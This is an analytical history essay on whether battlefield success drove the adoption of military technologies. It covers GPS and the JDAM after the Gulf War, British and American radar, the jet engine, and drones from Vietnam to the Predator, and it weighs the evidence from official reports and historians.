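After the war, the Army announced, without pressure, that it would fit GPS receivers to all its armoured vehicles, mainly to stop units that were lost or out of position from firing on each other, which had caused many of its casualties. The Air Force had built GPS, but according to the former Assistant Secretary, it still had no plan after the war to install it in its aircraft. He had to tell this to the House Armed Services Committee, whose staff were incredulous.

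Congress then passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1994 in November 1993, which barred the Pentagon, after September 2000, from spending money to buy or modify any aircraft, ship or armoured vehicle that lacked a GPS receiver. The act came more than two years after the war, which suggests that it owed less to wartime enthusiasm than to legislators' frustration with a service that had ignored the war's lesson. The act also supports Posen's argument that civilians have to push the military to change, although the Army's behaviour shows that soldiers' own experience can be enough when the users and the buyers belong to the same service.

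In 1983 the Pentagon planned to buy 20,350 GPS receivers. Its December 1994 report to Congress, which the RAND study reproduces, covers 161,298, about eight times as many. Part of this increase is due to the war and the legislation. But receivers also became much cheaper and lighter over those eleven years, so a forecast from 1990 would be a fairer baseline.

The satellite programme changed much less. In March 1994 the Air Force completed the same 24-satellite constellation it had announced in 1988. It declared the system fully operational in 1995, about seven years later than planned in 1983, so the war does not seem to have made up the lost time.

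### The bomb that GPS made possible

The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. The kit replaces the bomb's tail with one that has steerable fins, a GPS receiver and an inertial system, which tracks the bomb's movement with its own sensors. The bomb steers to coordinates the crew gives it before release, so it needs no view of the target.

GPS's founders wanted accurate bombing from the start, but in the 1970s they expected a receiver in the aircraft to tell the crew exactly where to release an unguided bomb. Putting the receiver in the weapon required smaller and cheaper electronics. In 1986 the Air Force started converting some nuclear cruise missiles to carry conventional warheads and steer by GPS, and B-52 bombers fired 35 of them at Iraq on the first night of the war. The former Assistant Secretary is therefore wrong to say that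 no weapon used GPS guidance in 1991 and that such weapons first appeared in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These errors are a reason for caution about his other dates.

The Gulf War led the Air Force to develop a cheap GPS-guided bomb. The weapons shown on television were mostly laser-guided bombs, which follow the reflection of a beam that someone keeps pointed at the target. Cloud, smoke and dust block the beam, and official evaluations later listed this among the air campaign's main limitations. After the war General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked for an inexpensive bomb that would be accurate in any weather. The service tested a bomb with combined GPS and inertial guidance in 1993, and McDonnell Douglas won the contract to develop the weapon, known as the JDAM, in 1995. In one later test, a bomb dropped in a snowstorm landed about a yard from its target, the Navy's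 programme manager told Nextgov. B-2 bombers first used JDAMs in combat in 1999, against Yugoslavia.

The case that the Gulf War was a turning point is stronger for the JDAM than for GPS itself. The head of the Air Force requested the weapon soon after the war, in response to a problem the fighting had exposed. But that problem was mainly the failures of a different weapon, the laser-guided bomb. GPS's success in guiding tanks and aircraft made satellite guidance a more credible remedy, and the cruise missiles of 1991 had shown that it could work. Given the work already done on satellite guidance, the Air Force would probably have built something like the JDAM eventually without the war, though perhaps not in the 1990s.

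### Civilian customers before and after

The war is also supposed to have created the civilian market, and a similar story is told about an earlier event. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, the White House announced that civil aircraft would be able to use GPS. Many histories call this the moment when the system opened to the public. Brian Weeden, a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, examined the claim in a 2025 paper and found no directive that changed the programme. In a 1973 memorandum, Clements had already told the designers to consider civilian users, and the Pentagon had announced a policy of civilian access in 1981. Weeden concludes that the 1983 announcement mattered instead because officials cited it in later arguments as the foundation of civilian use.

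A commercial market existed by the mid-1980s. Surveyors could use GPS with only a handful of satellites in orbit because they could wait for enough of them to pass overhead. GPS let them finish some jobs at a fifth to a tenth of the usual cost, and they bought receivers in growing numbers after a federal agency published draft standards in 1984. Their purchases supported manufacturers while the *Challenger* accident delayed new satellites, and paid for research on better equipment. Trimble, founded in 1978, went public in 1990. Much of the industry that supplied the Army in an emergency had therefore grown through sales to land surveyors.

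The RAND study nonetheless calls the war the commercial market's biggest boost. News coverage amounted to free advertising for Trimble and Magellan, and military orders helped manufacturers expand production, although they also interrupted commercial marketing during the fighting. After the war, Trimble's sales to customers outside the Pentagon grew from a fraction of its total to a majority. That comparison probably overstates the war's effect, because the earlier figure may come from a period when emergency military orders made up an unusually large share of the company's business.

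The United States also loosened its export rules soon after the war. Until 1991 most GPS equipment needed an individual licence to leave the country. From 1 September 1991 the Commerce Department treated civilian receivers as ordinary goods and kept strict controls on military ones, and exports came to supply 45 to 50 per cent of American manufacturers' sales. The change would probably have happened without the war, though the war may have strengthened the manufacturers' case. They had been lobbying because foreign competitors faced fewer restrictions, and as the Cold War ended, the United States and its allies relaxed controls on many other dual-use goods on the same date.

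Five years after the war, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* (1996) put the civilian market at about three times the size of the military one. Nextgov put total 1997 sales at more than $3 billion, only $90 million of it military, so the two estimates clearly count different things. Charles Trimble, president of Trimble Navigation, told Nextgov that prices had been falling by as much as 30 per cent a year, which would have expanded sales with or without a war.

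The government ended selective availability in May 2000, nine years after the war, for reasons that had little to do with the fighting. If anything, the war had given the Pentagon a reason to keep the error, by showing foreign armies what they could do with satellite navigation. But by the mid-1990s the Transportation Department was building a network to broadcast corrections that would cancel the error, so one part of the government was paying to undo the work of another. In March 1996 the Clinton administration announced that it would end the practice within ten years, which would give the Pentagon time to find other ways of denying GPS to an enemy. Weeden argues that the 1996 policy had a larger commercial effect than any other decision on space policy. A 2019 study for a US government standards agency estimated that GPS had brought the American economy $1.4 trillion in benefits, though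 it treated the figure as a rough order of magnitude.

### How other countries responded

China's reading of the war is the best documented foreign reaction. Its army in 1991, like Iraq's, was large and equipped with Soviet-designed weapons, and the speed of the Iraqi defeat alarmed its leaders. In January 1993 they adopted a new military strategy of preparing for local wars under modern, especially high-technology, conditions. The American political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, who traced the change through Chinese military sources in *Active Defense* (2019), attributes it to what the Gulf War revealed about modern warfare and to enough unity in the Communist Party for senior officers to act. China had already stopped preparing for an imminent total war in 1985, so the direction was not wholly new. The Chinese studies also covered stealth aircraft, precision weapons, electronic warfare and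 command networks. They show that the war changed Chinese strategy, but they are much weaker evidence that GPS in particular did so.

China began developing BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, before the 1996 missile incident that a retired Chinese officer said had prompted it. In March of that year, during a crisis over Taiwan's first direct presidential election, China fired missiles into the sea near the island. The officer, Xu Guangyu, told the *South China Morning Post* in 2009 that the army had lost track of two of them and suspected the United States of interfering with GPS, and that this humiliation had persuaded China to build its own system. But the engineer Chen Fangyun had proposed a two-satellite system in 1983, Chinese scientists had tested the principle with satellites in orbit in 1989, and the Chinese government's 2016 white paper on BeiDou gives 1994 as the start of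 the project.

The alleged interference is also doubtful. A GPS satellite broadcasts to about a third of the Earth's surface, so switching off the open signal would have disrupted civilian receivers across East Asia. Local jamming is possible, but Xu offered no evidence of it. The memory of the 1996 crisis may still have helped China's later global navigation system win funding. The system that China completed in 2000 covered only its own region and required users to transmit a signal, which made it poorly suited to guiding missiles. China began work on a system without these limits in 2004 and achieved global coverage in 2020. The general wish not to depend on a rival's satellites could also explain the funding.

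India's equivalent story dates from 1999, when Indian troops fought to remove Pakistani forces from mountain positions near Kargil in Kashmir. India is said to have asked the United States for GPS data on the area, been refused, and resolved to build its own system. The story circulates mainly in newspaper accounts written years later, usually without a document or a named official who made or refused the request. The usual version also misdescribes GPS, because anyone with a receiver could use the open signal in Kargil as elsewhere. Any refusal must have concerned the encrypted military signal or the removal of the deliberate error, which the United States switched off for everyone less than a year later. The Indian government approved its regional system in 2006 and launched the first satellite in 2013. Kargil may still have prompted the system, since space programmes are slow and officials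 may have argued for this one from 1999 onwards, but the seven years before approval leave room for many other motives.

China and India could see the risk of relying on American satellites without a battle to demonstrate it. The Soviet Union was launching its own navigation satellites before the Gulf War. The European Union had no comparable story of wartime humiliation, but it began its Galileo system in 1999, after the United States had turned down European proposals to share in running GPS. Weeden finds that American attempts to dissuade the Europeans only strengthened their support for Galileo.

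## Did combat make radar and the jet engine?

Britain paid for a national radar network before it had used one in battle, and it ordered jet engines into production a year before its first jet aircraft flew. In both cases officials acted on test results and feared German bombers. Combat had more influence in the United States, where the fall of France in June 1940 probably did more than any other battle to release money for radar research, although radar had little to do with the outcome of that battle.

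### Britain buys radar before the war

Radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. The waves travel at 300,000 kilometres a second, so a pulse that returns after a thousandth of a second has travelled 300 kilometres there and back, and the object that reflected it is 150 kilometres away.

In June 1934 A. P. Rowe, a civilian on the Air Ministry's scientific staff, read all 53 of the ministry's files on air defence and found almost no attempt to use science. He warned that Britain would probably lose a war that began within ten years (Allison 1981, *New Eye for the Navy*). In that summer's air exercises, fighters failed to intercept half of the daylight raids (DeGering 2018, *Radar Contact!*). The ministry set up a committee under Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the government on aviation. It also asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether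 a "death ray" could stop aircraft. Watson-Watt and his assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy to be detected.

Hugh Dowding, the air marshal responsible for research, wanted a practical demonstration before he committed scarce funds, according to Penley's *Early Radar History*. On 26 February 1935 Wilkins parked a van with a receiver near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry while a bomber flew up and down the beam. The receiver picked up reflections from the aircraft at up to about eight miles. The test showed only that an aircraft was somewhere nearby. Rowe, the only observer from the service ministries, later mocked accounts that put a crowd of senior officers at the scene. The Treasury released £12,300 on 13 April, according to Bawdsey Radar's *On This Day* (2025).

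Two months before Daventry, Robert Page of the US Naval Research Laboratory had picked up pulse echoes from an aircraft over the Potomac River. His equipment was closer to true radar than the van at Daventry, but American funding came slowly. Congress gave the laboratory $100,000 for research in 1935. In 1936, after failing to get an increase in funding, the US Army cut other projects to find $80,000 for its own. The British Treasury, by contrast, had earmarked £1 million by December 1935, according to Bournemouth University's *Work at Bawdsey Manor*. DeGering gives £60,000 for the first five stations, so the larger sum may cover the whole project.

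Since the test results were similar, something else must explain the difference. Allison points to the threat from Hitler's bombers across the Channel, and Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* likewise finds that Americans saw no pressing need. Allison also stresses that Britain had a new laboratory devoted to radar and backed by a cabinet-level committee, while the American projects competed with others inside existing laboratories. But the British government had created both bodies because of the German threat, so fear is the more basic explanation.

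Fear also helps to explain why the programme survived its first air exercise with radar, in September 1936, which was a disaster according to DeGering. Trials in April 1937 regularly tracked aircraft out to 80 miles. After another exercise that year with three stations, the government ordered twenty more in August, according to *Radar Personalities*. By April 1939 the network was keeping continuous watch on the east coast. DeGering counts 29 stations at a cost of about £10 million, while Allison counts 20.

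The Royal Air Force (RAF) had also learned to use the network. From August 1936 Tizard had fighters and ground controllers at Biggin Hill, near London, practise interceptions using a geometric rule. The controller drew a line from the fighters to the bombers, measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and sent the fighters off at the same angle to the line. The two courses formed the equal sides of an isosceles triangle, so aircraft flying at the same speed would meet at its tip. Experienced controllers soon did this by eye. Other staff learned to merge overlapping reports from several stations into one track.

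This organisation did owe something to combat in the First World War. After German raids on London, the British built a control room where staff plotted sightings telephoned in by observers. Radar later gave a similar system much better information. In Horowitz's terms, Britain already had much of the organisational capital that radar required.

### What the Battle of Britain proved, and to whom

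Between July and October 1940, about 600 British fighters faced about 1,000 German fighters and 1,400 bombers. Radar let controllers keep aircraft on the ground until a raid approached, which spared the RAF the constant patrols that would have worn out its pilots.

The British government was already buying early-warning radar before the Battle of Britain, but the battle affected what it bought next. When the Germans turned to night bombing, pilots needed a controller who could guide them to within a few miles of a single bomber, and a radar in the aircraft for the last stretch. The first ground station for guiding pilots this way began work on 18 October 1940, and twelve were on duty by January 1941. However, Tizard had predicted the move to night raids in 1935, and engineers had worked on airborne sets since 1936, so the bombing sped up an existing programme.

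German airmen learned the network's value in combat. Adolf Galland, a leading fighter pilot, called British radar and fighter control a bitter surprise and said the Germans had nothing like it. Germany had radar, which several countries had developed independently in the 1930s, but it lacked a system that connected radar to its fighters. The Germans had missed a chance to discover the British system in May 1939, when the airship *Graf Zeppelin* flew along the coast with radio receivers and its crew heard only static.

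American officers in Britain watched the battle closely, but some of the evidence that reached the United States was wrong. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, an official American report of 1945, says the Germans lost 185 of 500 aircraft on 15 September 1940. The RAF had announced that figure at the time, but German records later showed a loss of about 60. The exaggeration did not mislead anyone about the outcome, since the RAF survived and Hitler postponed his invasion, but it shows that official counts can be badly wrong even when the success is real.

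According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, the battle also tended to fix thinking about radar on static defence. Opponents of radar could say that an army planning to attack did not need it, and supporters overlooked its value in offence. By January 1943 American factories had delivered almost no radar designed mainly for attack, apart from sets for aiming ships' guns and some for finding vessels from the air. This fits Jervis's description of over-learning from a vivid success.

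### France, the magnetron or the battle

American spending on radar accelerated in 1940, when several possible causes arrived within months of each other.

| Month in 1940 | Events in the war | American decisions |
|---|---|---|
| May | Germany invades France and the Low Countries | Army adopts its long-range radar as standard equipment |
| June | Paris falls | President Roosevelt approves a civilian committee for weapons research |
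| July | Battle of Britain begins | The committee forms a group to study microwave radar |
| August | Germany attacks British airfields | Army signs a production contract for the long-range radar |
| September | Mass raids on London; British scientists reveal the magnetron | Navy and Army exchange radar secrets with Britain |
| October | Germany continues to bomb London by night | Navy orders a much larger research staff; the committee decides to found a microwave laboratory |

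The Army's decisions followed its own tests. At a demonstration for the Secretary of War in late 1939, its long-range set detected bombers more than 100 miles away, and the set became standard equipment two months before the Battle of Britain began. American officers who had visited Britain were already sending home enthusiastic reports of the radar network. DeGering credits these reports for a May 1940 order for the field armies to include radar in their air defences.

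The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) dates from the fall of France. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, had been discussing the poor state of American weapons research with other scientists since 1939. According to Xconomy's *Ten Minutes in White House Shapes World War II*, he took a one-page plan to Roosevelt on the day Paris was declared an open city and got approval in less than ten minutes. The NDRC could sign contracts with universities and companies without going through the armed forces. Bush later admitted that critics were right to call it a grab for authority and money.

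The new microwave group soon got stuck because no American laboratory had a transmitting tube that produced enough power at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, and by late August it was gloomy about its prospects. The group needed short waves because a radar beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 10 centimetres, an antenna one metre wide gives a beam of about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength the best airborne sets used, the same beam would need an antenna 15 metres wide, far too large for a fighter.

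Two physicists at the University of Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, had solved the problem in November 1939 with the cavity magnetron, a copper block with a ring of holes around a central chamber. Electrons circling in a magnetic field inside the chamber generate powerful short waves. Their first model produced 400 watts in February 1940. Engineers in France, Russia and Japan had built similar devices earlier but had not pursued them, according to *Tizard Mission* (2019), an article from IEEE AESS, a professional society for aerospace electronics.

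In November 1939, Tizard had suggested sharing secrets with the United States. Watson-Watt maintained that the Americans had nothing to teach Britain, and Winston Churchill was doubtful. The service chiefs came to support the idea on 18 May 1940, as the German army overran France, and the government agreed in July. The German victory therefore helped bring the magnetron to the United States and create the committee that used it.

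The Tizard Mission revealed the magnetron to the microwave group in late September. By mid-October the NDRC had decided to found a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), under the deliberately misleading name Radiation Laboratory. The laboratory was planned for a staff of 50 and grew to almost 4,000. The NDRC allotted it nearly $1 million to spend by July 1941. Admiral Harold Bowen, who ran the Naval Research Laboratory, complained that this was well over the total his laboratory had spent since it developed radar.

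Bowen's letters are the best evidence that British combat experience changed American minds. On 26 July 1940 he doubted that the British had working radar and thought they were tracking aircraft by the planes' own radio transmissions. After the mission's visit, his laboratory told the Secretary of the Navy on 4 October that Britain was ahead, and that much of what it had shared rested on wartime experience. Some 500 British engineers were working on radar, compared with 18 at the laboratory. The Navy's chief authorised a several-fold increase in research staff the same day. Edward Bowen, a physicist on the mission and no relation, thought its main effect was to persuade admirals and generals that "here was an operational tool that they had to have".

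The Navy saw the British equipment and heard about the battle in the same weeks, so nobody can say which persuaded it. But without the fall of France there would probably have been no civilian committee that summer and no mission in September, and without the magnetron the committee would have had little to spend its radar money on. These events don't explain the full scale of the programme, because American factories delivered most of the roughly $2.7 billion of radar they had produced by July 1945 after the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war.

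### What the research left behind

The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy expected radar to have only a mild immediate effect on peacetime life, by making travel safer, and expected more from the wider advance in electronics. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Radiation Laboratory had developed radar to guide blind landings and a long-range navigation system called LORAN. Both had obvious civilian uses, and American civil controllers began to use radar after the war. But the push for a national network of air traffic radar came from a focusing event unrelated to combat, the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, which killed all 128 people aboard. Congress then voted much more money.

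Microwave technology spread faster because companies had learned to make its components in bulk. Raytheon, a large wartime producer of magnetrons, was selling microwave ovens by the late 1940s, and in 1951 AT&T opened a chain of microwave towers that carried telephone calls across the United States. Brittain (1985), a historian of technology, writes that more than $2 billion of wartime radar spending gave the field momentum that lasted after the war.

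The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat tried to measure such effects across all wartime research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which absorbed the NDRC in 1941, signed more than 2,200 contracts worth about $7.4 billion in today's money. Gross and Sampat matched its contract records to patents, then compared places and fields that received a lot of the money with those that received little, before and after the war. In an invented example, patenting rises by 80 per cent in a well-funded county and by 20 per cent in a similar county without contracts. The method attributes the 60-point difference to the money, assuming that patenting would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both counties.

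NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* reports a delayed effect. Patenting in the funded places and fields jumped during the war, fell back to its old level, and then began a long rise. By 1970, American patenting in the technologies the OSRD had favoured was more than 50 per cent higher than in Britain and France. In communications and electronics manufacturing, a doubling of OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60 to 65 per cent higher employment in the 1970s. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory, annual patenting roughly doubled during the war, dropped back and then grew, while patenting in the state's other counties stayed fairly flat.

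The OSRD did not choose places at random, and the growth was concentrated in counties that were already inventive in the same fields. Gross told the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024) that these places had started at a higher level but had not been growing faster before the war. The effect of Cold War defence contracts is harder to separate out. They often went to the same laboratories and regions, so they may explain some of the later growth, although winning them may itself have been an effect of the wartime money.

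The study measures the effects of research funding, regardless of why the government provided it. Roosevelt approved the first of these bodies eighteen months before American forces entered the war. The results therefore support the view that war can redirect a country's technology for decades, but they do not show that a weapon's success in battle can do so.

### The jet engine before it fought

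A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot exhaust to push the aircraft forward and to drive a turbine that turns the compressor. Frank Whittle, an RAF officer, patented a design in 1930. The Air Ministry had already rejected the idea, largely because its expert, A. A. Griffith, doubted it. In 1936 Whittle and his backers formed a company, Power Jets. The ministry refused it money again in March 1937 after another negative report from Griffith, but the committee that considered the report recommended urgent research on gas turbines. *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a chronology of the company, shows that the ministry gave this work to its own research establishment. So officials had not ruled out jet propulsion in 1937, although they rejected Whittle's engine.

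The engine first ran in April 1937, and the ministry signed a contract for only £5,000 in March 1938. That June the company had only £1,200 left and struggled to raise private money because the Official Secrets Act now covered its work. On 30 June 1939 David Pye, the ministry's director of scientific research, watched the engine run at up to 16,000 revolutions a minute. In July the ministry agreed to buy it and ordered another for flight.

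Pye was impressed by a better engine than the one run in 1937, but war was also much closer, and the dates do not show how much each mattered. The first German jet flight cannot have influenced the British decision, because Ernst Heinkel's company flew the He 178 afterwards, on 27 August 1939, and in secret. Germany's air ministry had also started its own jet engine programme before that flight.

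The British ministry ordered a production version of Whittle's engine in April 1940, and in October it approved the twin-engined fighter that became the Meteor. The first British jet flew on 15 May 1941. Whittle believed that earlier support could have provided jets for the Battle of Britain, according to the University of Cambridge's *Frank Whittle*. This was optimistic, because Meteors did not reach the RAF until 1944, five years after the ministry backed him, and his team did not solve its worst combustion problem until October 1940.

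American interest also came before any jet had fought. General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army's air arm, asked for a study of jet propulsion early in 1941 after hearing of German work. He learned of Whittle's engine on a visit to Britain in April, a month before its first flight, and arranged for American production. An engine reached General Electric in October, and the Bell P-59 flew with copies of it a year later. The P-59 was no better than the best propeller fighters and never saw combat. Development continued despite this rather discouraging first American demonstration.

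### The Me 262 and the MiG-15

Germany's Me 262 entered combat in the summer of 1944 and was much faster than Allied fighters. Germany built about 1,400, but only a few hundred reached combat units. Engine problems were probably a greater obstacle than Hitler's insistence that the aircraft serve as a bomber, which popular accounts blame. Germany lacked heat-resistant metals, and many engines lasted no more than about 25 hours. By the summer of 1944, Britain already had Meteors in service and the United States was testing a second jet fighter, so the Me 262 did not persuade either country to start developing jets. German research had more influence than the aircraft's combat record. Captured data on swept-back wings, which delay the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound, led North American Aviation to redesign the fighter that became the F-86 Sabre.

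The Soviet MiG-15 had swept wings and a copy of a British engine that Rolls-Royce had sold to the Soviet Union, with government approval, after the Second World War. On 1 November 1950, just over four months into the Korean War, Soviet pilots used it to attack American aircraft near the Chinese border. It outperformed every fighter the United States then had in Korea. The US Air Force sent Sabres, which first fought MiGs on 17 December.

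This was a quick response, but the Sabre had first flown in 1947. The MiG can have caused only a small part of the spending that followed. President Truman originally requested about $13 billion for defence for the fiscal year that began in July 1950, and Congress eventually granted about $48 billion. Truman asked for the first $10 billion or so of the increase in July, more than three months before the MiG appeared. He asked for nearly $17 billion more on 1 December, but by then Chinese armies had entered the war and were driving American forces back. His advisers had also recommended a large military build-up in April, before the war began.

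The MiG's effect should be easier to see in the choice of aircraft. After MiGs badly damaged a formation of propeller-driven B-29 bombers in October 1951, the Air Force largely stopped sending them out by day. Fighter pilots in Korea told Lockheed's chief designer, Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, that they wanted to fly faster and higher, so his company built the F-104. The Air Force bought only about 300 of them, and most of the others went to allies. Working out whether the MiG raised the share of money going to jet fighters would require the Air Force's plans from mid-1950, broken down by type of aircraft.

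Jet airliners owed more to bombers than to these air battles. A British government committee had recommended a jet airliner in 1943, before any jet had fought, and the resulting de Havilland Comet flew in July 1949 and carried its first paying passengers in May 1952. Boeing built the 707 prototype with its own money, relying on experience from its jet bombers and hoping to sell the Air Force a tanker version. The 707's engines were a civilian version of those on the B-52, a bomber the Air Force had ordered to carry nuclear weapons. Rearmament during the Korean War increased Boeing's bomber production and probably made the prototype easier to afford. But the Comet's popularity with passengers, from 1952 until metal fatigue destroyed two of the aircraft in 1954, gave airlines better evidence of demand for jets than any air battle could.

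## Why did drones succeed in several wars before armed forces bought them in large numbers?

Military drones, which fly with no crew aboard, succeeded in several wars before armed forces bought them in large numbers. Britain, by contrast, ordered radar stations and jet engines before it had used either in battle. The US Air Force flew more than 3,400 drone missions during the Vietnam War, but by 1979 it had disbanded its drone group. Israeli drones helped win a famous air battle in 1982, but fifteen years later American forces still had only one new type of drone in regular service. They did not buy drones by the thousand until after 2001.

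### Vietnam and the failed expansion

In May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Soviet Union put its captured pilot on trial. Because a drone has no pilot to capture, the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency behind American spy satellites, paid the Ryan company to put cameras in a jet-powered target drone. Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, used declassified documents and interviews to reconstruct what followed. A transport aircraft released the drone, known as the Lightning Bug, from under its wing. The drone flew a programmed route and opened a parachute over friendly territory, where in later years a helicopter caught it in mid-air. Technicians then developed the film.

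The drones did some things that no crewed aircraft could. In February 1966 one flew over North Vietnam as bait and transmitted the signals of the missile that destroyed it, which helped engineers design jammers against that type of missile. In December 1972, when monsoon cloud hid the targets of a heavy bombing campaign, the Air Force relied almost entirely on drones to photograph the damage. But drones flew only about 3 per cent of American reconnaissance sorties over the whole war. Their navigation error was about 3 per cent of the distance travelled, so a drone was typically 6 miles off course after 200 miles, while a low-flying one had to pass within a mile of its target to get a useful picture. Before the 1973 ceasefire, the drones reached fewer than half of their assigned targets.

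Ehrhard searched for cases of pilots obstructing drones and found none of any consequence, contrary to popular accounts that pilots resented drones and let the programmes end after the war. He was an adviser to the Air Force's chief of staff when he published this, which is a reason for caution, but the budgets support his finding. Two successive chiefs of staff backed drones, and by 1972 the Air Force ran 14 of the 16 major American programmes. GAO's *Status of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft Programs* (February 1977) put planned spending over the next five years at about $700 million, mostly for two Air Force projects and one Army project. Within about two years the Air Force had lost both of its projects.

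Funding had followed the war, but the aircraft did not suit the next war the Air Force expected, against the Soviet Union in Europe. Soviet forces could jam the radio link to a drone, and European air traffic authorities doubted they could let unmanned aircraft share the sky with airliners. An arms-control treaty the United States signed in 1979 would have counted one of the new drones as a nuclear cruise missile because it could carry weapons. Running costs were just as serious a problem. By the Air Force's estimate, a drone unit able to fly 18 missions a day would cost $35.3 million a year. A wing of 72 F-4 fighters cost $25 million a year and could fly hundreds of missions a day.

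Secrecy also slowed the adoption of drones. The National Reconnaissance Office had paid for the Lightning Bug, so the Air Force had never had to weigh its price against that of fighters. When the agency gave up its drones in 1974, the drones had to compete for money in the ordinary budget, with few supporters who knew what they had done. The Pentagon did not publicly confirm their use over Vietnam until the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff showed Congress photographs they had taken of the 1972 bombing.

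### The Bekaa Valley and two American programmes

On 9 June 1982 Israel attacked Syrian anti-aircraft missiles in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. It sent decoy drones ahead, Syrian crews switched on their radars to track them, and Israeli missiles homed in on the radar signals. Other drones sent back live television pictures. By the usual count, Israel destroyed 17 of 19 missile batteries that day. It had used the same trick against Egypt in 1973, with American-made target drones. Jamming, radar aircraft and well-trained fighter pilots also contributed to the victory, so it is hard to say how much the drones mattered.

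According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012), the battle encouraged John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, to acquire drones. The Navy's loss of two aircraft over Lebanon in December 1983, during an attack on Syrian positions, gave him another reason. The Navy skipped the usual development stage and from 1986 bought nine systems of an Israeli-American drone, the Pioneer, with eight aircraft in each, for $87.7 million. As a result, according to *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Rodrigues, 1997), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, interference from ships' electronics and the difficulty of landing on board caused many crashes, and the Navy had to spend another $50 million to reach what it called a "minimum essential capability". The Pioneer was useful in the 1991 Gulf War, when it spotted targets for battleships' guns.

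The Army had been developing its own drone, the Aquila, since 1979. It first wanted an aircraft that four soldiers could carry and that would show a commander what was over the next hill. Officers later required it to also find targets by day and night, mark them with a laser for guided artillery shells, and survive Soviet air defences. To survive, it needed a radio link that resisted jamming, but the link degraded the video so much that operators struggled to find targets. GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* reported that the drone met all its requirements on only 7 of 105 test flights. The planned purchase went from 780 aircraft for $440 million to 376 for nearly $1.2 billion, which raised the price of each from about $0.6 million to $3.1 million. The Army gave up on the Aquila in 1987 after spending more than $1 billion.

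Washington Monthly contrasted Aquila's development bill with the roughly $30 million that Israel had spent on an improved drone. The comparison is a little unfair, because Israel did not need its drone to work through Soviet jamming in Europe, but it explains why the Bekaa victory did not help the Army, which was building a complicated drone when the battle had shown that a simple one could be valuable.

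The 1991 war had a similarly limited effect. American commanders lacked reconnaissance aircraft, and Charles Horner, the general who ran the air campaign, said afterwards that the Air Force should buy a cheap drone. The Air Force was already developing one with the Navy, and the war increased its interest. The estimated cost then rose more than 300 per cent, to $2.3 billion, and the Pentagon cancelled the project in October 1993. Rodrigues counted eight American drone programmes between 1979 and 1997, which together cost more than $2 billion. Only the Pioneer had become an operational system.

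### The Predator finds a war

The Predator began in the winter of 1992, when the leaders of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for continuous surveillance of the fighting in the former Yugoslavia. Satellites and fast aircraft could not provide it because they could not stay overhead. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the Secretary of Defense's office turned to the work of Abraham Karem, an Israeli engineer. The Pentagon's research agency had funded his long-endurance drone, Amber, but no service had adopted it. The officials developed Amber into the Predator with almost no help from the services.

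Two satellite technologies made the new aircraft far more useful than its predecessors. GPS solved the old navigation problem, and satellite relays removed a limit on the distance between drone and operator. Control and video signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curvature limits how far a ground station can reach. On flat land, its range is roughly 360 kilometres for a drone at 25,000 feet but only about 40 kilometres for one at 300 feet. With a satellite relaying the signals, the operator can be on another continent.

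The Predator first flew in July 1994, and a year later it was flying over Bosnia from Albania. The Air Force had declined to operate it there. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, then saw that its success had won over Congress and that the Army was likely to get it. He thought the Army would "screw it up", so he formed a Predator squadron in August 1995, before the aircraft had been assigned to the Air Force. The Secretary of Defense made that assignment in April 1996. Bosnia was arguably a turning point for the Predator, because a service that had refused the aircraft took it on within a year and paid for it from its own budget. However, rivalry with the Army was a large part of the reason, and the initial plan was for only 13 systems.

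The Air Force decided to arm the Predator before the war in Afghanistan made it famous. The House Armed Services Committee had supported arming it in 1996, but the Pentagon objected. A 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union was another possible obstacle, because it banned ground-launched cruise missiles of certain ranges and its definition seemed to cover armed drones. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, Predator crews could see targets but had trouble directing fighters to them. In 2000 General John Jumper, who had commanded American air forces in Europe during that war, ordered the Air Force to put missiles on the Predator. Government lawyers decided that the treaty did not apply, and the Predator fired its first Hellfire missile in flight in February 2001. Armed Predators were in action over Afghanistan on the first night of the American campaign, 7 October 2001. That December President Bush said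 the military "does not have enough unmanned vehicles".

### The boom, and what it consisted of

The Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon spending on drones rose from $284 million in fiscal year 2000 to $3.3 billion in 2010, almost twelve times as much. The whole defence budget grew about 2.4 times over the same period, so drones' share of it rose from about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent.

Spending was already rising before the war, though. The same report puts spending in fiscal year 2001 at about $667 million, more than twice the previous year's figure, and that fiscal year ended a week before the first strikes on Afghanistan. The two figures may not count exactly the same things, but Congress had also set a goal in 2000 that a third of the military's long-range strike aircraft should be unmanned within ten years, which suggests that legislators already wanted more drones.

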